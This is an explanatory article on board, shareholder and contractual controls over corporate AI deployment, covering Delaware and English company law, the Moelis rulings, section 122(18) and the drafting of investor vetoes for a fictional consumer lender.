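# Board and shareholder controls on how companies develop and use AI

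## Who decides how a company uses AI

Board and shareholder controls on AI are private rules that limit what a company may do with AI. Investors, founders and directors agree on the rules, which work through ordinary company law and so can exist whether or not a regulator has acted. They take three main forms. A veto lets its holder block a listed decision, such as putting an AI system into use, by withholding consent. A safety review is an assessment that the company must finish, and may have to pass, before it uses or releases an AI system. A reserved board seat gives someone answerable for risk a place on the board.

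Each of these controls takes a decision away from the people who would otherwise make it. In most companies those people are managers, and the shareholders and the board may never hear about the decision.

### Shareholders, directors and managers

Shareholders fund a company but do not run its business. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the *General Corporation Law* places the business "under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the company's founding document provides otherwise. Every other US state has an equivalent rule, according to the online law textbook Open Casebook.

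Shareholders have power over the people who decide how a company uses AI. They elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. They can sue directors who breach their duties. They also vote on a short list of large transactions, such as mergers, but not on decisions like buying an AI system to assess loan applications.

Directors act as a group. A board normally needs more than half its members present to hold a meeting, and decisions require a majority of those present. On a board of five, three directors can hold a meeting and two of them can make the decision. Delaware lets a board act without a meeting only if every director consents, so a single objector can force the others to meet, though they can then outvote the objector. The board may also delegate most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors.

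The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) explains that directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, because shareholders entrust them with their capital. The duty of care requires directors to make decisions on proper information. They must also be loyal, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own and making a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly because of the business judgment rule, which *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, calls the centrepiece of its corporation law. Under this rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. For example, a board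 that studied a serious report on a lending model before approving the model would be hard to sue merely because the model later failed.

A director named by an investor owes these same duties to the company and all its shareholders, so the director is not the investor's delegate. An investor that mainly wants information may prefer a board observer, who attends meetings and reads board papers but cannot vote and ordinarily owes no fiduciary duties.

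Some AI developers, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are public benefit corporations (PBCs). These are Delaware companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects and a stated public benefit. In a 2023 description of its governance, Anthropic wrote that this form gives its board legal latitude to consider effects on outsiders when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a particular AI system. It also conceded that the form has a weakness, because shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors and those outsiders cannot.

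In practice, managers have the most say over how a company uses AI, although they rank last in legal authority. The board appoints the chief executive and other officers and sets their duties, and the chief executive hires everyone else. The board delegates authority to managers and can limit or withdraw it. Unless the board does so, managers choose the company's software, suppliers and ways of working, and they make decisions about AI as part of those choices.

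### Why most AI decisions never reach the board

Delaware's statute does not list any technology decisions that directors must make themselves. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and on experts chosen with reasonable care. A board that meets several times a year could hardly work without this kind of reliance. *The Delaware Way* expects directors to read critically what managers give them, but only the information that is material to the decision before them, and many AI decisions never reach the board.

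Boards tend to see AI policies and summaries. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) found that 54% of the S&P 100, a group of very large American companies, disclosed board-level oversight of AI in their 2025 proxy statements (the documents companies send shareholders before the annual meeting). Of those companies, 63% had given the job to a committee. At Citigroup, a lender, the technology committee reviews information from management about the bank's approach to generative AI and its policies, practices and standards. A committee with that brief sees the rules under which managers adopt AI systems, but it need not review any particular system before staff start using it.

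Estimates of how much time boards give AI depend on the question asked. The *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) from NACD, the American association of company directors, found that more than 62% of responding directors set aside agenda time for the full board to discuss AI. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) drew on responses from 772 directors and executives worldwide. The two results are compatible because many boards discuss AI occasionally but not at every meeting. Neither survey measures how often boards approve or refuse a particular system, which would matter most to someone designing a veto.

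Boards are also short of AI expertise. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that S&P 500 companies credit 5% of their directors with AI experience, up from 1% in 2022, and that 17% of those boards have a technology committee. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% of directors at US public companies wanted stronger AI skills on their boards. Yet only 27% rated specialised expertise as very important when choosing the next director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture.

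Executives decide how a company uses AI, but which executive is responsible varies. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of security chiefs. At companies with revenue under $1 billion, the security chief most often had primary responsibility for AI governance (26%). At companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, it was most often the chief information officer (38%), and at larger companies a head of AI (22%), although only 73 respondents came from the largest group. Between 15% and 19% of respondents said no single executive was accountable. Some companies have also set up management-level councils to coordinate the work, according to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*.

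Even a clear line of responsibility can fail. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) cites research by the accounting firm EY, in which 47% of AI decision-makers said they knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. The figure is only a rough guide, because EY sells governance advice and respondents could have been referring to anything from one skipped form to a regular practice. It still casts doubt on controls that depend on staff submitting AI systems for approval.

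### Where the power is written down

A company can issue several classes of shares, each with its own votes and claim on profits, and it can let one class elect particular directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to prepare for offering shares to the public, shows how widely these rights can differ. A Class A share carries one vote. Class N shares, which belong mainly to business partners, have the same economic rights but almost no voting rights. The filing also provides for a single Class F share, which the co-founders are to hold through their own company and which would carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no economic rights. Class T stock, which belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects most of the directors.

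Wenger notes that several shareholder proposals about AI on Meta's 2025 ballot won high support from shareholders with no ties to the company, but Meta's two-class share structure masked that support in the overall result.

Rules about who decides how a company uses AI can appear in its charter, a shareholders' agreement or a board policy. The charter is the company's founding document, called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware and the articles of association in the UK. A shareholders' agreement is a contract among shareholders, usually with the company as a party. A board policy is an instruction from the directors to the people who work for the company, such as a rule that the risk team must test an AI system before it may refuse a customer.

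| Document | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | The company and every shareholder | In Delaware, normally the board and a majority of shareholder votes together | Yes, the state keeps it on file |
| Shareholders' agreement | Only those who sign | The signatories, on the terms they agreed | Usually not, in a private company |
| Board policy | Managers and staff | The board alone, by majority vote | Only if the company publishes it |

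A board policy is the quickest control to adopt and the easiest to drop. A shareholders' agreement is more durable but private, so outsiders may not know its terms. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, notes that earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required special approval for certain matters listed in a secret agreement. Delaware's rules on how much of a board's power a shareholder contract may take away have also changed since 2024, when Judge Laster held that the statute prevails over market practice.

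Investors with a minority of the votes have long used these documents to protect themselves. *Understanding Protective Provisions*, by the lawyer Ryan, explains that without special protection they would have little influence over decisions that change their risk, particularly where founders' incentives differ from theirs. Their vetoes, called "protective provisions" in American venture capital, usually cover changes to the share structure, sales of the company and governance, but not AI deployment. An investor with only the standard vetoes therefore probably has no say over how the company deploys AI.

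DLA Piper's *Financing your startup* (2025) distinguishes blocking rights, which stop an action, from approval rights, which force one. An investor with a veto over a lending model can stop the company from using it, but can't make the company build a fairer model or spend more on testing, except by negotiating for those changes in return for its consent.

### Releasing a model and using one

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic decides whether to train a model and whether to release it to others. Much of the danger lies in what other people could then do with the model, or in what it might do itself. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its risk framework, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person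 guiding each step. That finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

A developer can also stop at points other than release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards. A control that applies only to public release would leave a company free to use a dangerous model internally. Some developers have put part of this oversight at board level. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) describes OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as overseeing risk management. The committee draws its members from the nonprofit's board.

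An ordinary company usually takes a model that someone else built and decides whether to let it make or carry out decisions, such as whom to hire, which claims to pay and which customers to refuse. The people at risk are mainly its own customers and staff. It can be hard to tell when the company made this choice, because a supplier may add an AI feature to software the company already uses, or employees may stop questioning a tool that was supposed only to advise them. According to *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control.

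### Lindley Credit

Lindley Credit, a fictional consumer lender, is a company of this ordinary kind. Its parent company, a Delaware corporation, controls an Irish subsidiary that makes the loans. The group has annual revenue of €900 million, including €40 million from the subsidiary.

The founders hold 52% of the votes in the parent, the lead investor holds 28% and other shareholders hold 20%. The lead investor names one of the parent's five directors. Lindley wants an AI system to decide loan applications.

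If there is no special rule about AI, managers in Ireland can pick a system, perhaps with the approval of the group's head of risk, and start using it. The shareholders have no vote. If the investor's director hears of the plan and brings it to the parent's board, the other four directors can approve it over that director's objection. The investor couldn't replace the board even with the support of all the shareholders other than the founders, because the founders have 52% of the votes.

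How secure the investor's one seat is depends on whether it comes from the charter or a contract. If the charter gives the seat to a class of shares that the investor holds, Delaware law lets only holders of that class remove the director without cause. If the seat comes from a contract, the investor has only the protection the founders promised in it.

The Irish subsidiary has its own directors, who owe their duties to it under Irish law. The parent uses its votes as shareholder to appoint and replace them. The lead investor owns no shares in the subsidiary. If the investor negotiated a veto over AI systems that "the Company" deploys, and the agreement defined "the Company" as the Delaware parent alone, Lindley's managers could argue that the subsidiary doesn't need the investor's consent to adopt a system for its own loans.

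## Choosing the document that holds the control

Lindley's lead investor could ask for its veto over AI lending in any of several documents. Even if the wording were the same, four directors could delete the veto from one document at their next meeting, while in another it would still bind people who bought shares ten years later.

### Five documents compared

Investors usually put their vetoes in the charter or a shareholders' agreement. An investor can also ask for a side letter, a separate contract between it and the company, which other shareholders may never see. The board can write a control into a committee's terms of reference, which set out what the committee does and may decide. Even without owning shares, a lender or supplier can make its money or product conditional on how the company uses AI.

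| Document | Whom it binds | Who can amend it | Is it public? | Does it usually survive a stock-market listing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | The company and every shareholder, including later buyers | The board and a majority of votes, plus any class of shares with a separate say | Yes | Yes, in rewritten form, but investors' vetoes usually drop out |
| Shareholders' agreement | Those who sign | All the signatories, unless they agreed otherwise | Rarely, until the company lists | No, unless the parties sign a new one |
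| Side letter | The company and one investor | Those two | Rarely | No |
| Committee's terms of reference | The committee and the managers who report to it | The board alone | Listed companies publish those of their main committees | Yes, though the board can still rewrite them |
| Loan or supply contract | The company and the lender or supplier | Those two | Only if it is important to a listed company | Yes, until the contract ends |

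Investors tend to lose their vetoes when a company lists, because the vetoes normally belong to preferred shares, which convert into ordinary shares at that point. Shareholders' agreements and side letters commonly end on the same day by their own terms. Founders and bodies set up to protect a company's mission often keep their controls. Anthropic, for example, plans to keep the class of stock through which its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors when it lists.

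A contract can also let shareholders keep control rights after they lose their voting majority. *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026) describes an insurance business whose founders and other early owners signed an agreement with the company when it listed in 2018. The company needed their approval for mergers, new lines of business and decisions about senior officers as long as they held at least 10% of the shares. They later sold enough shares to lose their majority, but they kept the vetoes. In 2022 the company made the founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer, and the share price fell more than 21% in a day. An investor that wants to keep a veto over AI decisions after a company lists could ask for similar terms, though other shareholders have good reason to dislike them.

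Loan and supply contracts depend on a commercial relationship that may end. An AI developer could require Lindley to have a person review each application before the developer's model refuses it, but Lindley could then switch to another developer's model. A lender could impose the same condition, but its main concern is repayment, and it might waive the condition for a fee without asking any shareholder.

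A committee's terms of reference suit procedures that change often, such as which tests a model must pass. They are a poor place for a veto meant to restrain the board, since the board can rewrite them.

### Section 141(a) and the 2024 ruling

In Delaware, a veto in a contract can conflict with section 141(a) of the *General Corporation Law*, which puts the board in charge except where the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The section makes no exception for shareholders' agreements. If the charter limits the board's powers, the section lets whoever the charter names exercise them instead.

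Shareholders may still agree among themselves how to vote, because the votes are theirs. Hiatt (2025) contrasts these traditional agreements with "new wave" agreements, which the company signs with a shareholder. The new wave agreements often keep a favoured shareholder in control after its share of the votes has shrunk. A veto over AI deployment normally requires a new wave agreement, because the promise not to deploy must come from the company.

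Delaware courts have long tested such promises under *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), which holds that a promise fails if it removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment on management matters. The test gives little guidance on how far a promise may restrict directors, but for decades companies signed these agreements anyway.

One of them was Moelis & Company, an investment bank that listed in April 2014. Its agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, required the board to get his consent, through an entity he controlled, before taking any of eighteen kinds of action. These included borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget, appointing senior officers and signing material contracts. A veto over material contracts might cover a large purchase of AI software but would not cover a model that the company's own staff built.

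A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued in March 2023. In February 2024 Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, held that the eighteen consent rights together violated section 141(a). With those rights in place, Laster wrote, "the Board is not really a board." The ruling did not settle whether a shorter list would be legal, so a single veto over AI deployment might have survived, but a careful lawyer could not have guaranteed it.

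Laster distinguished governance agreements, whose purpose is to allocate control, from commercial ones. A bank may also restrict what a borrower's board can do, but the borrower accepts the restriction to get the loan. AI conditions in ordinary loan and supply contracts were therefore fairly safe. Shareholders' agreements were not, and Neff, Gerber and colleagues write in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* that the decision cast doubt on thousands of them.

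### Section 122(18)

Delaware's General Assembly responded within months with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which took effect on August 1, 2024. It added section 122(18), which lets a company make governance contracts with its shareholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The company may promise not to take an action specified in the contract, or to take it only with someone's consent. It may also promise that it or others, including its directors, will act in a certain way. A promise not to let an AI system decide loan applications without an investor's consent fits this wording.

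The new section applies only if the other party is a current or prospective shareholder, or someone who owns shares through an intermediary, and is contracting in that capacity.

The company must also receive something in return, and its board must decide the minimum it will accept. Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a Delaware law firm, reads this condition generously, so that the board need not name a figure as long as it approves an agreement under which the company clearly receives something. An investor that puts in new money in return for a veto easily meets the condition. If Lindley gave its existing investor a veto as a favour, it would be less clear that the condition was met, and it would help to record what the investor gave or gave up.

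Finally, the promise must be one that the charter could lawfully contain, and it must not conflict with the charter. A general statement in the charter that the board manages the business is not a conflict. But a charter can expressly deny the company the power to make such contracts, so an investor should read it before relying on section 122(18).

The section binds the company, not its directors personally. The directors still owe their fiduciary duties when they decide whether to sign, perform or break the contract. The statute removes the objection that a contract is the wrong kind of document for a veto, but a court can still refuse to enforce a contract that came from a breach of those duties.

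### The Supreme Court's reversal

On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling in the Moelis case. The court based its reasoning on the difference between void and voidable acts.

A void act never has legal effect, and neither the passage of time nor a later vote can make it valid. A voidable act stays in effect unless a court sets it aside, and the company can defend or repair it in the meantime. Suppose Lindley's investor uses its veto to refuse consent to a lending model. Lindley can ignore the refusal if the veto is void. If the veto is voidable, the refusal stands unless a court annuls the veto, and whoever challenges it may have waited too long.

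The Court of Chancery had reasoned that a contract in breach of section 141(a) was void, so the pension fund could challenge it at any time. The Supreme Court instead asked whether the company could have reached the same result by any lawful route. It relied on an earlier case in which a company gave two days' notice of a meeting when its bylaws required ten. The company could have given proper notice, so the decisions taken at the meeting were only voidable. Moelis & Company could likewise have put all its founder's consent rights in its charter, so those rights were only voidable even if the contract was the wrong place for them.

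The company could then raise the defence of laches, which defeats a claimant whose unreasonable delay would harm the other side. As Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains, the court applied a three-year limit by analogy and counted it from the signing of the agreement in 2014. It rejected the argument that each day the agreement remained in force was a new wrong. It also gave weight to the company's repeated disclosure of the terms, beginning with its listing prospectus. The fund lost because it had sued almost nine years after the signing.

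Disclosure therefore helps protect a control. If Lindley gave its investor a veto in a secret side letter, a shareholder who discovered it five years later would have a much better excuse for suing late than the pension fund had.

The justices never decided whether the eighteen consent rights broke section 141(a), because the fund had sued too late. They also could not apply the new section 122(18), which did not cover lawsuits already under way. The law is still unsettled on how much of a board's power a company can give up by contract without relying on section 122(18).

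Later cases have not settled the question. In May 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge in *Wagner v. BRP Group*. Ervine (2026), in *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis*, reports that the plaintiff also challenged how the company had applied the consent rights, but failed because the plaintiff did not allege that anyone had ever used them. An investor's veto over AI may therefore face its most serious legal challenge only after the investor first uses it.

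The Goosehead case ended in a settlement, which Laster approved in June 2026. The founders kept most of their vetoes but agreed that the board could override them when its fiduciary duties required. Laster inferred from the Supreme Court's reasoning that if all eighteen of the Moelis consent rights could have gone into a charter, a charter can apparently hold a long list of detailed vetoes, even over matters at the core of the board's work. On that reading, a charter could require an investor's consent before each new AI system goes live. But Laster expected the new approach's effect on other section 141(a) disputes to be harder to predict, according to LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void Corporate* (2026).

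### Does section 122(18) reach older agreements?

Many investors hold agreements signed before August 2024, and law firms disagree about whether the amendments apply to them. Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) states that the amendments "are not retroactive". Debevoise states that they apply to contracts regardless of when they were made, except those already in litigation.

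The Act supports Debevoise's reading. Section 6 applies the changes to "all contracts made by a corporation", whether made before or after August 1, 2024, but excludes any lawsuit "completed or pending on or before such date". Akin Gump is right that the new section did not affect the Moelis case, but this was because of the date of the lawsuit, not the date of the agreement.

Debevoise's summary is also slightly too broad, since the exception covers lawsuits and not the agreements behind them. On the plain wording, section 122(18) would apply to a new suit brought today over an agreement that was in court in July 2024.

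Cook (2026), ruling in *Masimo Corporation v. Kiani*, used section 122(18) to uphold a clause that sent disputes to California in a chief executive's employment agreement first signed in 2015. An investor with a pre-2024 agreement can therefore rely on the section, except in a lawsuit that was already pending or finished by August 1, 2024.

### Giving the veto to an outside safety institute

An investor that does not want to judge AI systems itself might prefer that Lindley obtain the consent of an independent safety institute that owns no shares. Section 122(18) allows this, but how the parties arrange it matters.

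The section limits who can make the contract with the company, but it does not place the same limit on who can hold the consent right. A company may promise to obtain the approval of "one or more persons or bodies", which "may include" directors and shareholders. The words "may include" introduce examples, so they do not exclude an outsider. The investor could sign a contract with Lindley that names the institute as the body whose consent Lindley needs. The investor would then be the natural party to enforce it, since the institute would not have signed.

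If the institute contracts with Lindley directly, section 122(18) does not apply, because the institute is not a shareholder. Lindley would have to rely on section 122(13), its general power to make contracts. The official synopsis of the 2024 Act confirms that companies may still use that power to give similar rights to people who are not shareholders. But section 122(13) does not contain the words "notwithstanding section 141(a)", so the contract would raise the question that the Supreme Court left open in Moelis.

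The outcome would then depend largely on whether a court saw the contract as commercial. In *Masimo*, Cook used a list of features of governance agreements that Laster had set out in 2024. Such agreements tend to include a party from inside the company, last indefinitely and show no obvious commercial exchange, though none of these features is essential. If Lindley paid the institute to test one model and promised not to launch the model until it passed, the contract would look like a purchase of testing services. A permanent right to block any AI system, for no fee, would look much more like governance.

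Lindley could try to avoid the problem by selling the institute a single share. That might work, but the institute would still have to contract as a shareholder, and Cook expressly declined to define the full scope of that phrase. Courts also look past labels. Ervine, in *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement* (2026), reports the law firm Fenwick's advice that companies should be careful how they describe agreements about control, because Masimo's description of its contract as a "poison pill" counted against it.

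A charter provision is safer. Section 141(a) lets a charter give the board's powers to other people, who need not be shareholders. Delaware also has special rules for close corporations, which are companies with few shareholders that choose this status in their charter. The Delaware Code's *Agreements restricting discretion of directors* (2023) allows holders of a majority of a close corporation's voting stock to agree with an outsider to restrict the board. The shareholders who sign take on responsibility that would otherwise fall on the directors. Lindley is not a close corporation, and few companies that raise money from professional investors are.

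### English law

English law makes a different distinction, between what a company can promise and what its shareholders can promise one another. The leading case is *Russell v Northern Bank Development Corporation*, which the House of Lords decided in 1992 on appeal from Northern Ireland. A company and its shareholders had agreed that the company would issue no new share capital without the consent of all of them. The judges held that the company could not bind itself in this way, because it could not contract out of its statutory power to increase its capital. The shareholders' promises to one another were valid, however, because they concerned only how each would vote.

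Using an AI system is an ordinary business decision, so *Russell* does not stop an English company from promising to seek consent first. But under *Russell* the company cannot validly promise never to change its articles, so an investor whose veto is in the articles should have the other shareholders promise to vote against removing it. The articles can also protect the veto by setting stricter conditions for changing it than the usual three-quarters vote.

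Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. A director does not breach this duty by following an agreement that the company has duly made, even if the agreement restricts the directors' future discretion, or by acting in a way that the company's constitution authorises.

The exception in section 173 applies whether or not the other party is a shareholder. An outside safety institute's contract with an English company is therefore legally more secure than it would be in Delaware, though the directors must still believe in good faith that the contract is good for the company.

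### Shareholder resolutions on AI

Shareholders who have no veto can still propose a resolution at a listed company's annual meeting. In the United States these resolutions are usually advisory, so the board may decline to act even if a majority votes in favour. They commonly ask the board to publish a report.

A shareholder resolution that ordered the board to withdraw an AI system would conflict with section 141(a), because it would take a management decision away from the directors without any basis in the charter. Shareholders cannot amend the charter on their own, because in Delaware the board must first propose the change. They can adopt bylaws, but the Delaware Supreme Court held in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008) that a bylaw can also violate section 141(a) if it restricts the directors' discretion too much.

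AI resolutions have followed this advisory pattern. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal failed with about 37.5% of the vote. Even if it had passed, Apple would have had no legal duty to write the report or change how it used AI. Getting a proposal to a vote also became less certain in 2026, because the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, stopped reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot.

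A large vote can still influence directors, who may face opposition at the next election if they ignore it. This gives shareholders some influence over a company's general approach to AI, but it is too slow to stop a particular launch. British shareholders have more power. Under the standard articles of association, they can direct the board to take or refrain from a specific action by a three-quarters vote, though few campaigns on AI could expect to get that much support.

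### A document for Lindley

Lindley should put the veto in its Delaware parent's charter, as a right attached to a separate class of shares that the lead investor holds, and put the working details in a shareholders' agreement.

An ordinary charter provision would give the investor little protection, because the board and the founders, with their 52%, could vote to remove it. The charter should therefore require the consent of the investor's class to change or remove the veto, which Delaware permits. The consent requirement should also cover mergers, since a merger can change the charter too.

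A veto in the charter also avoids the legal doubts about contracts. Section 141(a) expressly allows a charter to limit the board, so the investor would not need to show that it gave anything in return or that it had signed in the right capacity. The veto would bind the holders of the other 20% of the votes and anyone who bought shares later, without their signatures.

A charter's drawbacks are that anyone can read it and changing it takes time. Lindley won't want to publish its error thresholds for lending models or hold a shareholder vote whenever a test changes. Delaware lets a charter refer to facts outside it, provided the charter clearly explains how those facts affect its terms. The charter could therefore state the veto and refer to a list of covered AI uses in the shareholders' agreement. The investor would need a say over changes to that list, or the founders could make the veto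 meaningless by removing uses from the list.

The founders and the parent company should both sign the shareholders' agreement. The founders can promise to vote their shares in support of the veto. The parent can promise to use its control of the Irish subsidiary to stop it from deploying a covered system without consent, which matters because the subsidiary makes the loans. The test procedures can go in a committee's terms of reference, where the board can update them quickly.

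None of this would normally survive a listing, because the investor's shares would convert and the agreement would end. The investor could ask now for a replacement agreement that takes effect on listing and lasts as long as the investor holds at least, say, 10% of the shares. The founders would probably resist, since new investors might pay less for shares in a company bound by such an agreement.

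If the founders refuse any charter amendment, the investor's next best choice is a contract under section 122(18). The investor should insist that the founders sign it along with the company. If only the company signs, the founders could still vote to add a conflicting provision to the charter, which would make the contract unenforceable to the extent of the conflict.

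## Writing a veto over an AI deployment

Lindley's lead investor will probably have to draft the veto itself, whichever document it goes in. Venture investors usually start from model documents that their trade associations publish, but the AI terms those associations had added by the end of 2025 were statements of fact about the company, which give an investor no power to stop anything.

### What investors obtain now

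American deals commonly start from the documents of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024) includes an optional paragraph on generative AI, in which the company states that it uses AI tools lawfully and within their licence terms, has not fed confidential information into tools that train on what users type, and has not used the tools to create important intellectual property in a way that it believes would weaken its ownership. None of these statements concerns what an AI system may decide about a customer. The law firm Day Pitney (2024) traced such statements to investors' worries about leaked secrets, intellectual property and coming legislation.

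The statements also describe only the day the investor pays. Lindley could sign them in March and let an AI system start refusing loans in April without breaking them. NVCA's definition of "the Company" is worth copying, though. For most of these statements it includes the company's subsidiaries, so using it in the veto would cover Lindley's Irish subsidiary.

British practice is similar. UK Private Capital's *Model Documents for Early Stage Investments* (2025) added AI warranties to the agreement under which investors buy shares. These warranties are also statements of fact. The association's summary of changes to its shareholders' agreement lists new promises on bribery, money laundering, tax evasion and sanctions, but no right of consent over AI.

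Foley's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* describes a later American revision that touched AI only through national security rules on foreign investment and data. NVCA (2026) announced another revision of seven documents on November 16. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* page lists the model charter as revised, so anyone drafting a veto now should check the new edition first.

A veto over a particular technology has a precedent. In 2018 the NVCA added an investor veto over offerings of tokens and cryptocurrency to its model charter, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. That veto extended investors' usual say over how a company raises money, whereas a veto over AI lending would give them a say in its daily operations.

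No investor veto written specifically for AI deployment appears to be public, but most such agreements are private, so this is weak evidence that none exists. OpenAI's arrangements include an approval right over "safety and security", but the phrase is undefined and of little use as a model for drafting.

The terms an investor can get also depend on how much the company needs its money. *When Everyone Wants In*, the law firm Goodwin's account of the most competitive AI deals of 2026, describes founders who control the board, hold shares with ten votes each and have vetoes of their own. Those vetoes can cover sales of the company, new funding, changes of direction and the hiring of executives. A founder might use the veto over changes of direction to stop a board from withdrawing an AI product.

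Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, relayed a report of still stronger terms at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Under the deal then in negotiation, Murati would have one more board vote than all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would have five votes to their four. The founding team's shares would also carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. A reserved board seat would give an investor little power against such a founder, so the investor would need a veto that did not depend on winning a board vote.

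Investors who spoke to Garfinkle called the arrangement rare. Goodwin reports that outside a narrow group of deals, most still include standard terms, including investors' vetoes. Lindley is not a famous AI laboratory, so its investor can reasonably ask for one more veto beyond the usual ones.

The founders may offer a narrower veto. In competitive deals, investors sometimes can veto a sale only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their money. A similar financial threshold would work badly for AI. If Lindley's veto covered only businesses that bring in at least 5% of group revenue, it would miss the Irish subsidiary, which brings in 4.4%.

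### Choosing the trigger

The trigger is the event that requires the company to ask for consent. A drafter can define it by the technology, its use, what the system is allowed to do unsupervised, or what tests show it can do.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness | What a routine update does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Any AI system" | Covers spam filters as well as loan decisions | Could require consent every time, even for trivial changes |
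| Use | Lending, hiring | Managers can call a system "advisory" | Changes the system while the use, and so the consent, stays the same |
| Unsupervised action | Spending money, signing contracts | Misses harmful decisions that involve neither | Can add new powers to software already in use |
| Measured capability | A set score on a hacking test | Depends on who tests and how hard they try | Makes the last test result out of date |

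"Any AI" is the easiest trigger to write, but it is the first to fail. Lindley's staff would need consent for a phone keyboard that predicts words, and after a few weeks they would stop asking. If the agreement left "AI" undefined, the two sides could also argue about whether the term covered the statistical scorecards that lenders have used for decades.

A trigger based on use focuses the investor on the decisions that can hurt people. Its weak point is usually the verb that describes the use. If the veto covers only systems that "decide" loan applications, managers can have an employee click "approve" on each of the software's recommendations and say that the employee decided. The veto should also cover systems that make recommendations.

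Triggers based on unsupervised action suit AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using a company's accounts and software, but they suit Lindley less well. Refusing a loan doesn't create a contract, so a trigger limited to signing contracts would let a system reject every applicant in Ireland without the investor's consent. Spending limits have a different problem, because an agent limited to €1,000 per payment can make any number of €900 payments.

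Capability triggers make the most sense for AI developers. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is one example, though reaching it requires stronger safeguards, not an investor vote. A company that wants a low score can test less thoroughly, and better tools can make a model more capable without any change to the model itself. Capability matters little for a lender, because a weak model can wrongly reject loan applicants as easily as a strong one.

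Lindley's investor should therefore choose a trigger based on use and add a separate rule for updates. If Lindley later lets AI agents pay suppliers, the parties can add a trigger for unsupervised spending.

### Who holds the veto and what the holder sees

Morrison Foerster explains that investors' vetoes take two forms, requiring consent from either the holders of preferred shares or the director the investor named. A director's duties would rule out refusing a system just because refusal suited the investor. Goodwin notes that founders exercise their own vetoes as shareholders partly to reduce this conflict. Lindley's investor should do the same, although a shareholder that uses a veto heavily can sometimes acquire duties of its own.

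A single named holder of the veto can respond faster than a class of shareholders that has to vote. It can also more easily withhold consent to get a favour in return, which is one reason to set deadlines and limit the grounds for refusal.

The veto holder needs enough information to judge each request. A request should identify the system and its version, the decisions it will make, its error rates for different groups of applicants, its known faults and how to switch it off. Lindley could also repeat the NVCA's statements about generative AI in each request to keep them current.

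Some of this information is commercially sensitive. If the lead investor also owned part of a rival lender, the rival could learn from Lindley's test results which borrowers Lindley turns away. UK Private Capital added optional wording that lets a board restrict what it gives to strategic investors, meaning investors with more than a financial interest. But a veto holder needs the test results to judge a system, so Lindley would do better to send them in full to named reviewers who promise not to share them.

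### Deadlines, silence and emergencies

Without a deadline, an investor can block a system by never replying. The time allowed should match the work involved. Ten business days is enough to read a test report and question the people who wrote it, but probably not enough to commission independent tests.

The parties must also agree whether silence counts as refusal or consent. If it counts as refusal, a reviewer who is on holiday can block a product launch without meaning to. If it counts as consent, Lindley could put an AI system in charge of loans even though its request went to a spam folder. A reasonable compromise is to treat silence as consent only after Lindley has sent a complete request and then a reminder to two named people.

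Disputes over whether a request is "complete" can bring the delay back. An investor could keep finding one more missing document, but allowing it only one set of questions, early in the period, limits this. Lindley could also keep sending requests with little detail in the hope that nobody reads them, so restarting the period when it answers the investor's questions helps limit the problem.

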